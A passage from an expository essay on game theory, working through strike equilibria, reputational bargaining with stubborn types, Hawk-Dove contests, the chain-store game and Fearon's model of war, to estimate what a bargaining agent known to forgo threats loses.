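| 60 | 60 | 52.6 | 81.1 |
| 90 | 90 | 52.6 | 90 |

A union with an old wage of 30 could therefore lose up to 36.8 by never striking. At 60, it could still lose 21.1, but it does better by never striking than by always striking. At 90, it loses nothing, because the most it could expect in the next round after a strike is 94.7, which is worth 85.3 now, less than the 90 it gets by working. *Strikes and Holdouts* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which strikes happen only when the real wage is low.

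It is harder to say whether such a strike counts as a threat. Suppose the firm has just rejected a proposal from the union with an old wage of 30. If the union strikes, it gets nothing in this round and 63.2 from the next, which is worth 56.8 now. If it doesn't, the firm concludes that it will never strike and pays it 30 from then on. The union therefore prefers to strike, so by the test used earlier it is giving a warning rather than making a threat.

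But the union wants to strike only because the firm will respond by offering more. If the firm were certain that the union would never strike, it would treat a strike as a mistake and keep offering 30, and the union would have no reason to strike. A union that has given up only threats must therefore make sure the firm doesn't think it has given up strikes too. Otherwise it could lose as much as if it had given them up.

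These maximums show how much a union might lose by giving up strikes, but they are not forecasts. Chun and colleagues point out that Fernandez and Glazer's model has so many equilibria that predictions are nearly impossible, and that the strategies behind them are hard to justify in the real world. We need evidence from real unions to know how much a union would actually lose.

In some of these equilibria, the union strikes for several periods before settling, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. Each side keeps to the pattern because it expects worse terms if it deviates. Chun and colleagues note that such strikes can last longest when the old wage is low and the firm is very profitable. Fernandez and Glazer thought the same reasoning might apply to tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general. So although Nash's model guarantees that nobody will carry out a threat,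 full information alone does not.

Chun and colleagues offer another reason why fully informed sides might fight, which is that being ready to fight costs money even in peacetime. In their model, the union campaigns among its members and the firm builds up stocks before each round of pay talks. If the union strikes and loses, it dissolves, and neither side has to prepare again. The two sides will keep the peace only if:

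2*C* ≥ (*e*u + *e*f) × δ(1 − λ)/(1 − δ)

Here *C* is what a strike costs each side, *e*u and *e*f are what the union and the firm spend on preparations in each period, δ is their discount factor and λ is the union's chance of winning. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and the two sides together spend 2 per period on preparations, the right-hand side is 9. A strike that costs the two sides less than 9 between them is then cheaper than continuing to prepare for one.

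In Nash's model, threats reduce payoffs only when someone carries them out, so the model leaves out spending on preparation. Suppose each side in the example with 100 to share had to spend 4 to keep its threat ready. An agent would then lose 6 by restraint instead of 10. Two armed sides would get 46 each, compared with 50 each if both were restrained. Each side would still do better by arming, whatever the other did, because it would gain 10 by spending 4. If each side had to spend more than 10 to keep its threat ready, neither would gain by arming, and restraint would leave an agent better off even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

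## What changes when counterparts are unsure how stubborn an agent is?

In Schelling's story of the oath, everyone knows who belongs to the cult, but most real bargainers have to guess whether the other side will back down. This uncertainty can make an agent lose more by being known for restraint, because a counterpart who might have sworn a binding oath can get better terms from it even without having sworn one. But the agent can also use uncertainty to protect itself, by leaving its own restraint in doubt.

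Economists model doubt about an agent's stubbornness with stubborn types, bargainers that always insist on a fixed share and never accept less. Other bargainers are flexible, meaning they do whatever benefits them most at the time, which may include pretending to be stubborn. A stubborn bargainer who forever turns down 40 out of 100, even though 40 is better for him than nothing, is carrying out a threat to refuse. An agent that has given up all threats is therefore flexible, and counterparts who know about its restraint also know that it is flexible. An agent that has given up only harming others can still be stubborn, provided its counterparts understand that it may still refuse offers.

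### When only one side might be stubborn

Myerson worked out the simplest case in his 1991 game theory textbook. Two bargainers take turns making offers. One is certainly flexible, and the other has a small chance of being a stubborn type that insists on, say, 80 out of 100. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain that if both are patient, the one who might be stubborn gets close to 80 even when he is flexible, whichever of them loses more from delay. This holds however small the chance of stubbornness is, as long as it isn't zero and offers can follow one another quickly enough.

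To see why, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the counterpart is a stubborn type, who never relents. The counterpart keeps demanding 80, and the agent can have 20 now. Delay leaves the agent worse off, so it will hold out only if it thinks the counterpart may soon relent. Suppose it will wait another week only if there is at least an even chance of that happening during the week. If it waited ten weeks, the chance of the counterpart insisting throughout would be at most 1 in 1,024. But that chance must be at least 1 in 1,000, because a stubborn type would always insist. The agent must therefore give in before the ten weeks are up.

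The rest of the proof shows that the agent gives in much sooner. Shortly before the agent's last possible moment for giving in, a flexible counterpart knows that it can get 80 by insisting a little longer, so it won't settle for much less. The agent can then hope for only slightly more than 20, and it will wait for so small a gain only if the counterpart is quite likely to relent within most of the time that remains. The same is true of the time left after that. If offers are frequent, the argument can be repeated until the required chances of relenting add up to more than the counterpart's whole chance of being flexible. The agent must therefore accept almost immediately.

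A restrained agent could therefore lose most of the surplus to a counterpart who has no means of commitment. When both sides are known to be flexible and are equally patient, they split the surplus of 100 about evenly. If the agent is known to be flexible but there is slight doubt about whether the counterpart is, the counterpart gets 80 and the agent gets 20.

The result depends on what kinds of stubbornness people think possible. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 12* that the proof fails if some types insist on 80 for a while and then accept anything. An agent that thinks it may be facing one of these types has good reason to wait. In *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Wolitzky (2011) studied a related model where the two sides can sign binding contracts, and found that almost any efficient division becomes possible if people cannot immediately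 tell different stubborn types apart.

Being able to leave also helps. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Compte and Jehiel in which either side may be stubborn and either can walk away. Suppose two sides are dividing 100. Stubborn types demand 60, two flexible bargainers would settle at 50 each, and leaving is worth 45 to each side. A flexible bargainer who became convinced that the other side was stubborn would leave, because accepting would yield only 40. Pretending to be stubborn therefore gains nothing, so two flexible bargainers stop pretending and split the 100 evenly. With full information, the option to leave would have made no difference, because 45 is less than the 50 each side gets from the deal. The option protects the agent less well against moderate demands. If a counterpart could pass for a type that insists on 54, the agent would get 46 by accepting, which is still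 better than leaving.

### When both sides might be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extended Myerson's analysis to two bargainers who might both be stubborn. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being a type that insists on 60 out of 100, and a deal loses value to both at a rate of 5% a week. Their demands add up to 120, so they can agree only if at least one gives way. At any moment, each can concede, taking 40 and leaving the other 60, or keep waiting.

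Bargainers could also change their offers, but this is no better than conceding. A new offer reveals that the bargainer is flexible, and by Myerson's result the other side can then get about 60 by continuing to insist. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, likens changing an offer to admitting defeat.

A flexible bargainer who waits is putting off a payment of 40, which costs her 2 a week. If the other side concedes first, she gets 60 instead of 40. Waiting and conceding are equally good for her if the other side concedes at a rate of 10% a week:

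5% × 40 = 10% × (60 − 40)

If the other side conceded more slowly than this, she would give up immediately. If it conceded faster, she would keep waiting, and then the other side would have no reason to concede. The two can stay in balance only if each concedes at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If α1 and α2 are the shares they demand and *r*1 is side 1's discount rate, the rate at which side 2 concedes is:

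*r*1 × (1 − α2)/(α1 + α2 − 1)

Stubborn types never concede, so the longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely he is to be stubborn. Imagine 100 bargainers, of whom 10 are stubborn. After seven weeks about half have conceded, and the stubborn 10 make up 20% of those left. After 14 weeks they make up about 40%, and after 21 weeks about 80%. At 23 weeks only the stubborn bargainers remain. If both sides are stubborn, which happens 1% of the time, they never agree.

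A flexible bargainer is equally willing to concede at any time during the 23 weeks, so she can't expect more from waiting than from conceding at the start, which would give her 40. Two flexible bargainers therefore expect 80 between them, although there is 100 to share. The other 20 goes in delay. We can check this from the length of the dispute. One side or the other concedes at a combined rate of 20% a week while the deal loses value at 5% a week, so by the time they agree, the 100 is worth on average about:

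100 × 20/(20 + 5) = 80

This matches Abreu and Gul's general result for two identical sides that each demand a share α. Each flexible bargainer gets 1 − α, and the total loss is at least 2α − 1.

### What happens to an agent that is certainly flexible?

Now suppose people think there is a 1% chance that the agent is stubborn, but still a 10% chance that its counterpart is. The agent would have to hold out for 46 weeks before anyone was sure it was stubborn, while the counterpart would have to hold out for only 23. At 23 weeks, a flexible agent would concede because it would have nothing to gain by waiting longer. A flexible counterpart would expect this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would give the agent a reason to concede even earlier.

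Abreu and Gul show that the only stable outcome is for the weaker side to concede at the start often enough that neither side is weaker if bargaining continues. Here, 90 of every 100 such agents concede immediately, and one of the remaining 10 is stubborn. An agent that gets past the start therefore has a 10% chance of being stubborn, the same as its counterpart.

If the agent's chance of being stubborn is zero, holding out cannot make anyone more suspicious, and it always concedes at once. The table gives the results when the counterpart's chance is 10% and both sides demand 60:

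| Chance that the agent is stubborn | How often it concedes at once | A flexible agent expects | A flexible counterpart expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | 50 | 40 |
| 10% | Never | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| 1% | 90% | 40 | 58 |
| 0 | Always | 40 | 60 |

The agent gets 40 whether its chance of being stubborn is 10% or zero, but at 10% it may have to wait for months, while at zero it gets the 40 immediately. As long as the demands stay at 60, an agent that people first thought was as likely as its counterpart to be stubborn loses nothing when they learn that it is flexible, and the counterpart gains the 20 that would have been lost to delay. The agent would have received more than 40 only if people had thought it more likely than its counterpart to be stubborn.

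But a counterpart that knows the agent is flexible has no reason to demand only 60. Suppose the largest demand made by any of the counterpart's possible stubborn types is 90. Abreu and Gul prove that as the agent's chance of being stubborn falls to zero, the counterpart's payoff rises to that largest demand, so the counterpart can demand 90 and the agent accepts 10.

Against an agent that might be stubborn, the same demand usually fails. Suppose the agent demands 60, the counterpart demands 90, and each then thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is stubborn. The agent loses little by waiting, because conceding would give it only 10. The counterpart loses more, because conceding would give it 40. To keep each other indifferent between waiting and conceding, the agent has to concede at four times the counterpart's rate, so suspicion that the agent is stubborn also grows four times as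 fast. The counterpart can make up for this only by conceding at the start, which it does 82% of the time. A flexible agent therefore gets 51 on average.

In this example, the agent gets 10 if the counterpart is certain it is flexible, and 51 if the counterpart sees a 10% chance that it isn't. Even if the counterpart demanded 60, the agent would get 40 in the second case. The agent therefore loses at least 30 when the last doubt about its flexibility disappears, because that doubt made large demands risky for the counterpart.

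### When stubbornness is very unlikely on both sides

We might expect all this to stop mattering if hardly anyone is stubborn. What happens depends on whether the doubt disappears on one side or on both. If it disappears only for the agent, the counterpart takes nearly everything. If it shrinks on both sides at a similar pace, and stubborn types exist for every kind of demand, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears too and patience sets the split. With discount rates *r*1 and *r*2, side 1 gets:

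*r*2/(*r*1 + *r*2)

Two equally patient sides get 50 each. If one side's discount rate is 5% and the other's is 10%, the more patient one gets two thirds. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers gives the same shares when offers are frequent and both sides make them equally often.

The side that demands less has an advantage because its opponent comes to suspect it of being stubborn more quickly. Suppose two equally patient sides are dividing 100, and one demands 50 while the other demands 60. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stubborn, the side demanding 60 concedes immediately 75% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, it does so 94% of the time. This figure approaches 100% slowly as stubbornness becomes rarer, so the limit is only a rough guide to bargains in which stubbornness is merely uncommon.

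The case where both demand 60 is an exception. If that is the only demand stubborn types make, two identical sides still expect 40 each, however unlikely stubbornness is, because neither is ahead of the other. Abreu and Gul show that almost any difference between the two sides' demands or discount rates would remove this waste as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero.

People may also be unsure how patient the other side is. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, studied a bargain in which side A's discount rate is known but side B's could be either of two values. Each side also has a very small chance of being stubborn. Suppose A's rate is 10%, and B's is 10% nine times out of ten and 5% otherwise. If stubborn types can only name a fixed demand at the start, the sides agree almost immediately on the terms A would get from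 the patient version of B. A gets a third of the surplus, although B is probably no more patient than A.

The outcome can be very different if some stubborn types stay silent for a time before naming their demand. The patient version of B can then use silence to distinguish itself from the impatient version, which loses more by waiting. Agreement may take much longer, and in many cases A gets more than it would if it knew it faced the patient version. A bargainer whose type is uncertain therefore doesn't always get the terms its strongest possible type would get if it were recognized. The result depends partly on which tactics a stubborn bargainer might plausibly use.

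### How much a little doubt is worth

Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Kambe (1999) that shows how an agent's share changes as doubt about it shrinks. In Kambe's model, everyone starts out flexible, but after making a demand, each side has a known chance of becoming unable to accept less. In equilibrium, the two make demands that add up to exactly 100 and agree at once. If they are equally patient and their chances of becoming stubborn are *z*1 and *z*2, side 1's share is:

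ln *z*2/(ln *z*1 + ln *z*2)

The chances enter as logarithms because suspicion grows exponentially during a dispute, so even a large difference at the start takes only a limited time to make up. If the counterpart's chance is 1 in 10, the agent gets:

| Chance that the agent becomes stubborn | Agent's share of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 |
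| 0 | 0 |

Suppose counterparts are 99% sure that an agent is restrained, and 1 in 10 unrestrained agents become stubborn. The agent's chance of being stubborn is then 1 in 1,000, and it gets 25, half of what an ordinary bargainer would get. If counterparts were completely sure that it was restrained, it would get nothing.

These figures assume that both sides know the exact probabilities and reason perfectly about each other's strategies. Wolitzky (2011), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asked what a bargainer can guarantee itself without those assumptions. The counterpart only has to choose its best course given what it believes, and believe that there is at least a chance ε that the bargainer will stick to its announced demands. Against a counterpart that is itself unlikely to be stubborn, the bargainer can be sure of about this share:

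1/(1 − ln ε)

This share is 30% if the chance is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000 and 7% if it is one in a million. To secure it, the bargainer first demands that share, then raises the demand just fast enough to make up for any delay. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a discount rate of 5% a week, it would start by asking for 13 out of 100 and reach the full 100 after about 41 weeks. The demand starts low because a counterpart facing a small demand gains little by resisting and so gives in sooner.

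A restrained agent can hold out in this way without breaking its own rule. While the counterpart may still relent, waiting is at least as good for the agent as conceding, so waiting is not a threat. Refusing would be a threat only once there was no hope of a better offer, and a flexible bargainer never refuses at that point. The agent only has to avoid telling people that it will eventually give in. This may be hard for an honest agent if someone asks, because an unrestrained agent would readily say that it never backs down, so counterparts may take silence as a sign of restraint.

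In the example with two demands of 60, a flexible agent always concedes within 23 weeks unless its counterpart concedes first. Anyone who sees it concede learns that it is flexible, so an agent whose disputes are public may be able to rely on counterparts' doubt about its stubbornness only until it first gives in. A firm can lose its reputation for fighting off new competitors in the same way.

Doubt about whether an agent is stubborn protects it less if stubborn types would be visibly harming the other side during the bargaining. Abreu and Pearce model two sides that can hurt each other before they agree. They find that when stubborn types are possible but very unlikely, each side can get close to the share it would get under Nash's method, which accounts for threats. It does this by copying a type that demands that share and carries out Nash's threat in every period until the other side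 gives in. A restrained agent can copy a stubborn type that only waits, but if stubborn types would attack from the first day, a single peaceful day shows that it isn't one.

Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, found a similar problem when one side can take the dispute to a court or an arbitrator, or go to war over it. In their model, a party with a strong case issues an ultimatum as soon as it gets the chance, while a party with a weak case may bluff. If parties with weak cases issue ultimatums less often than parties with strong ones, each week without an ultimatum is some evidence that the case is weak. If they bluff so much that they issue ultimatums more often, a week without one suggests that the case is strong. The option to issue an ultimatum can therefore help a party with a weak case, but only if the other side thinks the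 case is moderately likely to be strong. When strong cases are very rare, the option never helps, and it does serious damage if chances to use it come often.

Suppose both sides have a discount rate of 5% a week, strong cases are very rare, and the parties can make a wide range of demands. Without the court, each side gets half of what they are bargaining over. If a party with a strong case would get chances to go to court at a rate of 20% a week, the potential challenger's share falls to a fifth, because it is treated as though its discount rate were 20%. An agent that wants to leave its restraint in doubt may therefore do better if it has few visible chances to carry out a threat than if it has many and never takes them.

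## Does an agent that never retaliates invite attack?

Counterparts who are sure of an agent's restraint can demand more from it in bargaining, and may also be more willing to attack it and take what it has. The Hawk-Dove game, from biology, is a simple model of this danger. Male animals of the same species compete for mates and territory but seldom fight as dangerously as they could. In many species of snake, for example, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) set out to show in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that such caution can benefit the individual animal as well as its species.

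Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analyse a version with only two strategies. Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured animal loses *C*. A dove displays but retreats if the other animal fights. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win *V* or lose *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing but escapes unhurt. When two doves meet, each gets *V*/2 on average.

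Suppose that nobody can tell hawks from doves, and that *h* is the share of hawks. The average payoffs are:

Hawk: *h* × (*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*) × *V*

Dove: (1 − *h*) × *V*/2

The hawk's payoff minus the dove's comes to (*V* − *hC*)/2, so doves do better once the share of hawks exceeds *V*/*C*.

If the prize is worth 40 and an injury subtracts 100, the threshold is 40% hawks. A dove then meets another dove 60% of the time and gets 20 from each, for an average of 12. A hawk gets 40 from each dove and loses 30 on average to each hawk, so it also averages 12. If the share of hawks rises to 60%, doves average 8 and hawks lose 2. If it falls to 20%, doves average 16 and hawks 26. Natural selection keeps the share near 40%, because whichever type is doing better multiplies. Everyone then averages 12, although members of an all-dove population would get 20 each.

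A dove that others cannot recognize does reasonably well because nobody singles it out. Hawks fight everyone, and the dove avoids the injuries they inflict on one another.

### When others can see who will fight

Now suppose everyone can see whether the agent is a hawk or a dove, and some counterparts can choose how to act. Against a known dove, such a counterpart gets 40 by fighting and 20 by holding back, so it fights and the dove gets 0. Against a known hawk, it would lose 30 on average by fighting and get 0 by giving way, so it gives way and the hawk gets 40.

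A known hawk loses only when it meets another hawk that is committed to fighting, which costs it 30. If there are no other doves and *k* is the share of counterparts that are committed hawks, a known hawk gets:

40 × (1 − *k*) − 30 × *k* = 40 − 70*k*

A known dove gets 0 from every counterpart, so being a known hawk is better until *k*, the share of counterparts who are committed hawks, exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. When *k* is 40%, the known hawk gets 12, the same as when types were hidden. If a fifth of counterparts were doves, the known dove would get 4 on average, and being a known hawk would be better only until *k* reached 51%.

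Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal might gain from being maniacal in a way that others could easily recognise and could not fake. They gave as a possible example the adult male elephant in musth, a periodic state in which dark fluid runs down its face. Other elephants avoid a male in musth, and he may keep some of the status he gains even after musth ends.

Counterparts usually can't see an agent's type, but they may see how its last contest ended. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) adds "eavesdroppers" to the Hawk-Dove game. An eavesdropper fights opponents that lost their last contest and gives way to those that won. When the animals are unrelated, the prize adds 40 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 100, the stable population is 40% hawks, 46% eavesdroppers and 14% doves. Winning deters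 some later attacks, so animals have more reason to fight. Both sides fight in about 33% of contests, compared with 16% without eavesdroppers, and the average payoff falls from 12 to 3.7. Doves win only 9% of their contests, but they get the same 3.7 as everyone else because they are never injured in a fight. Public records therefore lower a dove's payoff, but not necessarily below a hawk's.

### Fighting only when attacked

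A retaliator starts peacefully and fights only if the other side attacks. If the prize is worth 40 and an injury subtracts 100, a retaliator gets 20 against a dove or another retaliator, the same as a dove would. Against a hawk it loses 30, while a dove would lose nothing. If players can't see each other's type, a retaliator therefore never does better than a dove in the same population. It does worse if there are any hawks, so it can benefit from fighting back only if doing so prevents attacks.

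It can do that if others know what to expect. A counterpart that is free to choose would lose 30 by attacking a known retaliator and gets 20 by leaving it alone. The payoffs when everyone can see the agent's type are:

| Counterpart | Known dove gets | Known retaliator gets | Known hawk gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Committed hawk | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Retaliator | 20 | 20 | −30 |
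| Dove | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If every counterpart is either a committed hawk or free to choose, a known retaliator does better than a known dove until committed hawks exceed 40% of counterparts, but it does worse than a known hawk. If every counterpart is instead either a retaliator or free to choose, the known retaliator does better than the known hawk once retaliators exceed two sevenths of counterparts, or about 29%.

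Maynard Smith and Price tested retaliation in a computer simulation, with 2,000 contests for each pair of strategies. The animals took turns, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60, a serious injury cost 100, a scratch cost 2, and an animal that escaped serious injury could gain up to 20 by finishing quickly. The simulation included doves, which they called mice, and bullies, which attack first but retreat from an opponent that keeps fighting. The average payoffs were:

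| Strategy | Against a dove | Against a hawk | Against a bully | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 29.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 |

In a population of retaliators, hawks and bullies do badly and die out. A dove does as well as a retaliator there because nobody starts a fight, so it benefits from the retaliators' deterrence without retaliating itself.

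That protection lasts only while doves are rare. Maynard Smith and Price also included a "prober", which usually behaves like a retaliator but occasionally attacks to test its opponent, and keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't fight back. A prober gets 56.7 against a dove and 26.9 against a retaliator, while a retaliator gets 29 against either. Doves therefore invite attack in this model once they make up more than 7% of the population, because probers then do better than retaliators.

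Besides retaliation, a mixture of hawks and bullies is stable, according to a correction by Gale and Eaves that Maynard Smith and Parker report. With the payoffs in the table, the mixture is about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, and each gets about 20.4. A dove in that population would get 19.5, and a retaliator would get 11.4. Where most others are aggressive, an agent does worse by always fighting back than by never fighting back.

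An animal that fights back over a prize of 40 loses 30 on average, but it would lose nothing by retreating. In a single contest, its readiness to fight is therefore a threat, and a restrained agent would have to give up that readiness unless it deliberately made an exception for retaliation.

### Twenty markets to defend

The case for fighting back is stronger when an agent faces a series of challengers, each of whom has seen how it treated the earlier ones. Economists study this with Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. One firm, the incumbent, has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the incumbent either shares the market or starts a price war. Suppose the incumbent gains 2 from a market without a rival, gets 0 from a shared market and loses 1 in a price war. A rival gains ½ if the incumbent shares, loses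 ½ if the incumbent fights, and gets 0 by staying out. It therefore enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is below one half.

If everyone knows these payoffs, threats of a price war don't work. In the last town, the incumbent has no later rivals to impress, so it shares the market. In the town before that, a price war would cost it 1 and change nothing in the last town, so it shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so rivals enter all 20 markets and the incumbent gets 0, the same as if it were known never to fight. This result seems unreasonable to many people. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st rival should do if the incumbent has fought all 100 before it. By Selten's reasoning, that rival should still expect the incumbent to share.

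*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) found that a very small doubt overturns this result. Suppose rivals think there is a 1% chance that the incumbent is tough and will fight every time, perhaps because it enjoys fighting. An ordinary incumbent, which would rather share any single market, now has a reason to behave like a tough one.

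We can work out how long this deters rivals by starting at the end. The last rival knows that an ordinary incumbent won't fight, so it stays out only if the chance of toughness is above ½. In the town before, an ordinary incumbent can fight just often enough that a price war would raise the chance of toughness to exactly ½. If the chance is *p* beforehand, the total chance of a price war is then *p* ÷ ½, or 2*p*, and this is above one half if *p* is above ¼. One town earlier, *p* has to be above ⅛. In general, a rival with *n* markets left, including its own, stays out if:

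*p* > (½)^*n*

A 1% chance that the incumbent is tough is above (½)^7 (0.8%) but below (½)^6 (1.6%). Rivals therefore stay out of the first 14 markets, and the incumbent never has to fight there. The 15th rival faces a 32% chance of a price war and enters. If the incumbent fights, the chance that it is tough rises to about 3%, which gives the next rival reason to hesitate.

An ordinary incumbent expects 28 from the 20 markets, compared with 0 if it is known never to fight. With 1,000 markets, the same 1% chance would protect the first 994. The loss from known restraint therefore grows with the number of challengers, and nearly all of it comes from removing their last small doubt about whether the incumbent will fight. Bargainers who might be stubborn had the same advantage over those known to be flexible.

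Such a reputation is also easy to destroy. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals allow for a small chance that the incumbent always fights and a small chance that it always shares. If it shares even once, they know it isn't the type that always fights. Fighting later challengers can't restore its reputation, and rivals enter every later market.

Milgrom and Roberts mention some businesses that may have fought new competitors to deter later ones. Early in the twentieth century, government studies in the United States and Britain found many cases in which ocean shipping companies used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the companies were trying to deter later entrants or only to beat the current one.

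An incumbent may still deter some rivals even when every rival knows it is ordinary. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that each rival may be unsure whether the others know. Such a rival expects the incumbent to fight to impress the others, so it stays out. For deterrence to fail completely, everyone must know that the incumbent won't fight, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. An agent that announces its restraint publicly comes much closer to meeting this condition than one whose counterparts each find out privately.

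### What a small chance of toughness guarantees

The chain-store result is a special case of a theorem in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989). The theorem concerns a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all earlier play. The long-lived player would most like to commit to some course of action, such as always fighting entry. If opponents think there is any chance that it is a type that always acts this way, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as it would if it really were committed.

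The proof depends on how often opponents can be surprised. Suppose that the incumbent fights every time anyone enters. Whenever a rival thought a price war less likely than not and then saw one, the chance that the incumbent is tough at least doubles. Starting from 1%, it can double only six times, because a seventh would take it above 100%. At most six rivals can therefore make the mistake of entering. In general, if the initial chance is μ and an opponent gives the right response whenever it thinks the action has at least probability *q*, the number of mistakes is at most:

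ln μ / ln *q*

In the chain-store game, a rival that stays out doesn't learn how the incumbent would have responded to entry. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the incumbent wanted that rival to stay out.

At worst, all the mistakes come first. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the resulting lower limit on the player's average payoff, where δ is its discount factor, κ is the greatest number of mistakes, *u** is what it would get if committed and *u*min is the least it can get while acting that way:

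δ^κ × *u** + (1 − δ^κ) × *u*min

Suppose the incumbent has an endless series of markets to defend. With six mistakes, a payoff of 2 from deterrence and a loss of 1 from each price war, it is guaranteed an average of at least 1.21 per market if δ is 0.95, and 1.82 if δ is 0.99. It has no such guarantee if entrants see no chance that it is tough. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, stresses that opponents must give the committed type a strictly positive probability, and they give it none when an agent is known never to fight.

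The theorem is less helpful to an unrestrained agent if it keeps meeting the same opponent. Wolitzky explains that an equally patient opponent may hold out for as long as the agent is willing to keep proving that it is tough. Kreps and Wilson find that if both sides might be tough, they end up in a damaging standoff, much like two bargainers who might each be stubborn. Reputation can also wear away when opponents see only unreliable signs of what the agent did. A restrained agent loses less in these situations, because it would have gained less from a reputation for fighting.

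Sharing a market with a rival even once may also drive the incumbent out of business. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) studies a chain-store game with this risk. If rivals always act the same way when they hold the same beliefs about the incumbent, and the risk is high enough, the incumbent always fights and nobody enters. Without that condition on rivals' behaviour, there are equilibria in which even an extremely patient incumbent gets almost nothing. The prospect of better treatment later tempts it to share the first market, even though it will probably go out of business before then.

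### Why a restrained agent is not always a dove

A dove gives way to anyone who fights it, however much is at stake, but a restrained agent gives way only when it would rather not fight at that point. If the prize is worth 40 and an injury means a loss of 100, it retreats, because fighting would lose it 30 on average. If the prize is its home, worth 120, it fights, because fighting gains it 10 on average and retreating gains it nothing. Maynard Smith and Parker note that owners often have more at stake than intruders, since they have already explored the territory and built a nest. If the same territory is worth only 40 to an intruder, attacking such an owner would lose it 30 on average, so an intruder that knows how much the owner values the territory has good reason to stay away.

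In the chain-store model, a restrained incumbent can also fight more often than we might expect. Kreps and Wilson define a tough incumbent as one that does better by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because its costs are low. Rivals can know that an incumbent is restrained without knowing its costs. If they still see a 1% chance that fighting pays, an ordinary incumbent wants to fight any early entrant, because sharing would lose it the later markets. Its announcement that it will fight is therefore a warning rather than a threat, since it would want to fight when the time came. The incumbent faces the same difficulty as a union that gives up threats but not strikes. If rivals take its restraint to mean that it will never start a price war, they will enter anyway, and it will have no reputation to protect by fighting.

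The Hawk-Dove game also leaves out the option of refusing without fighting. In the game, an attacker gets the prize as soon as the dove retreats, which describes a fight over territory fairly well. But an attacker who wants a signature, a password or a day's work needs the victim's cooperation, so refusing offers the same protection, and carries the same risk, as it did for Parfit's threat-ignorer. Refusing is little use against a burglar, who can take the goods without the owner's agreement.

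## When do the savings on conflict outweigh the worse terms?

An agent that gives up threats can recover what it loses in bargaining only by avoiding fights. Whether it can do that depends on why fights happen at all, since two sides that would both lose by fighting should be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, studied this puzzle in relations between states. In his example, two states are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average:

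0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than $30. Deals that benefit both sides also exist when one side is stronger. A state that would win 80% of the time expects $60 from war and its enemy expects nothing, so both would gain from a 70–30 split. To explain a war, we have to explain what kept the two sides from making such a deal.

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes often prevent a deal, because the sides can usually pay each other or take turns. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He put more weight on two other obstacles: states hide what they know from each other, and they cannot always bind themselves to keep a deal.

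### Asking for more and risking a fight

Suppose state A can seize part of a territory worth 100, and state B must then accept the loss or go to war. As before, each would win half the time, and war would cost A 20. If A knows that war would also cost B 20, it takes 70. That leaves B with 30, which is what B expects from war, so B accepts.

Now suppose A knows only that war would cost B something between 0 and 40, with every figure equally likely. B will fight if A takes more than 50 plus that cost. A's options are:

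| A takes | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 50 |
| 80 | 75% | 42.5 |

A does best by taking 60, although this leads to war a quarter of the time. Compared with taking 50, A gains 2.5 on average, while the two sides together lose 6.25. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, since the other side is more likely to accept a larger offer. Fearon proved that A will run some risk of war under very broad conditions, as long as its own costs are not too large.

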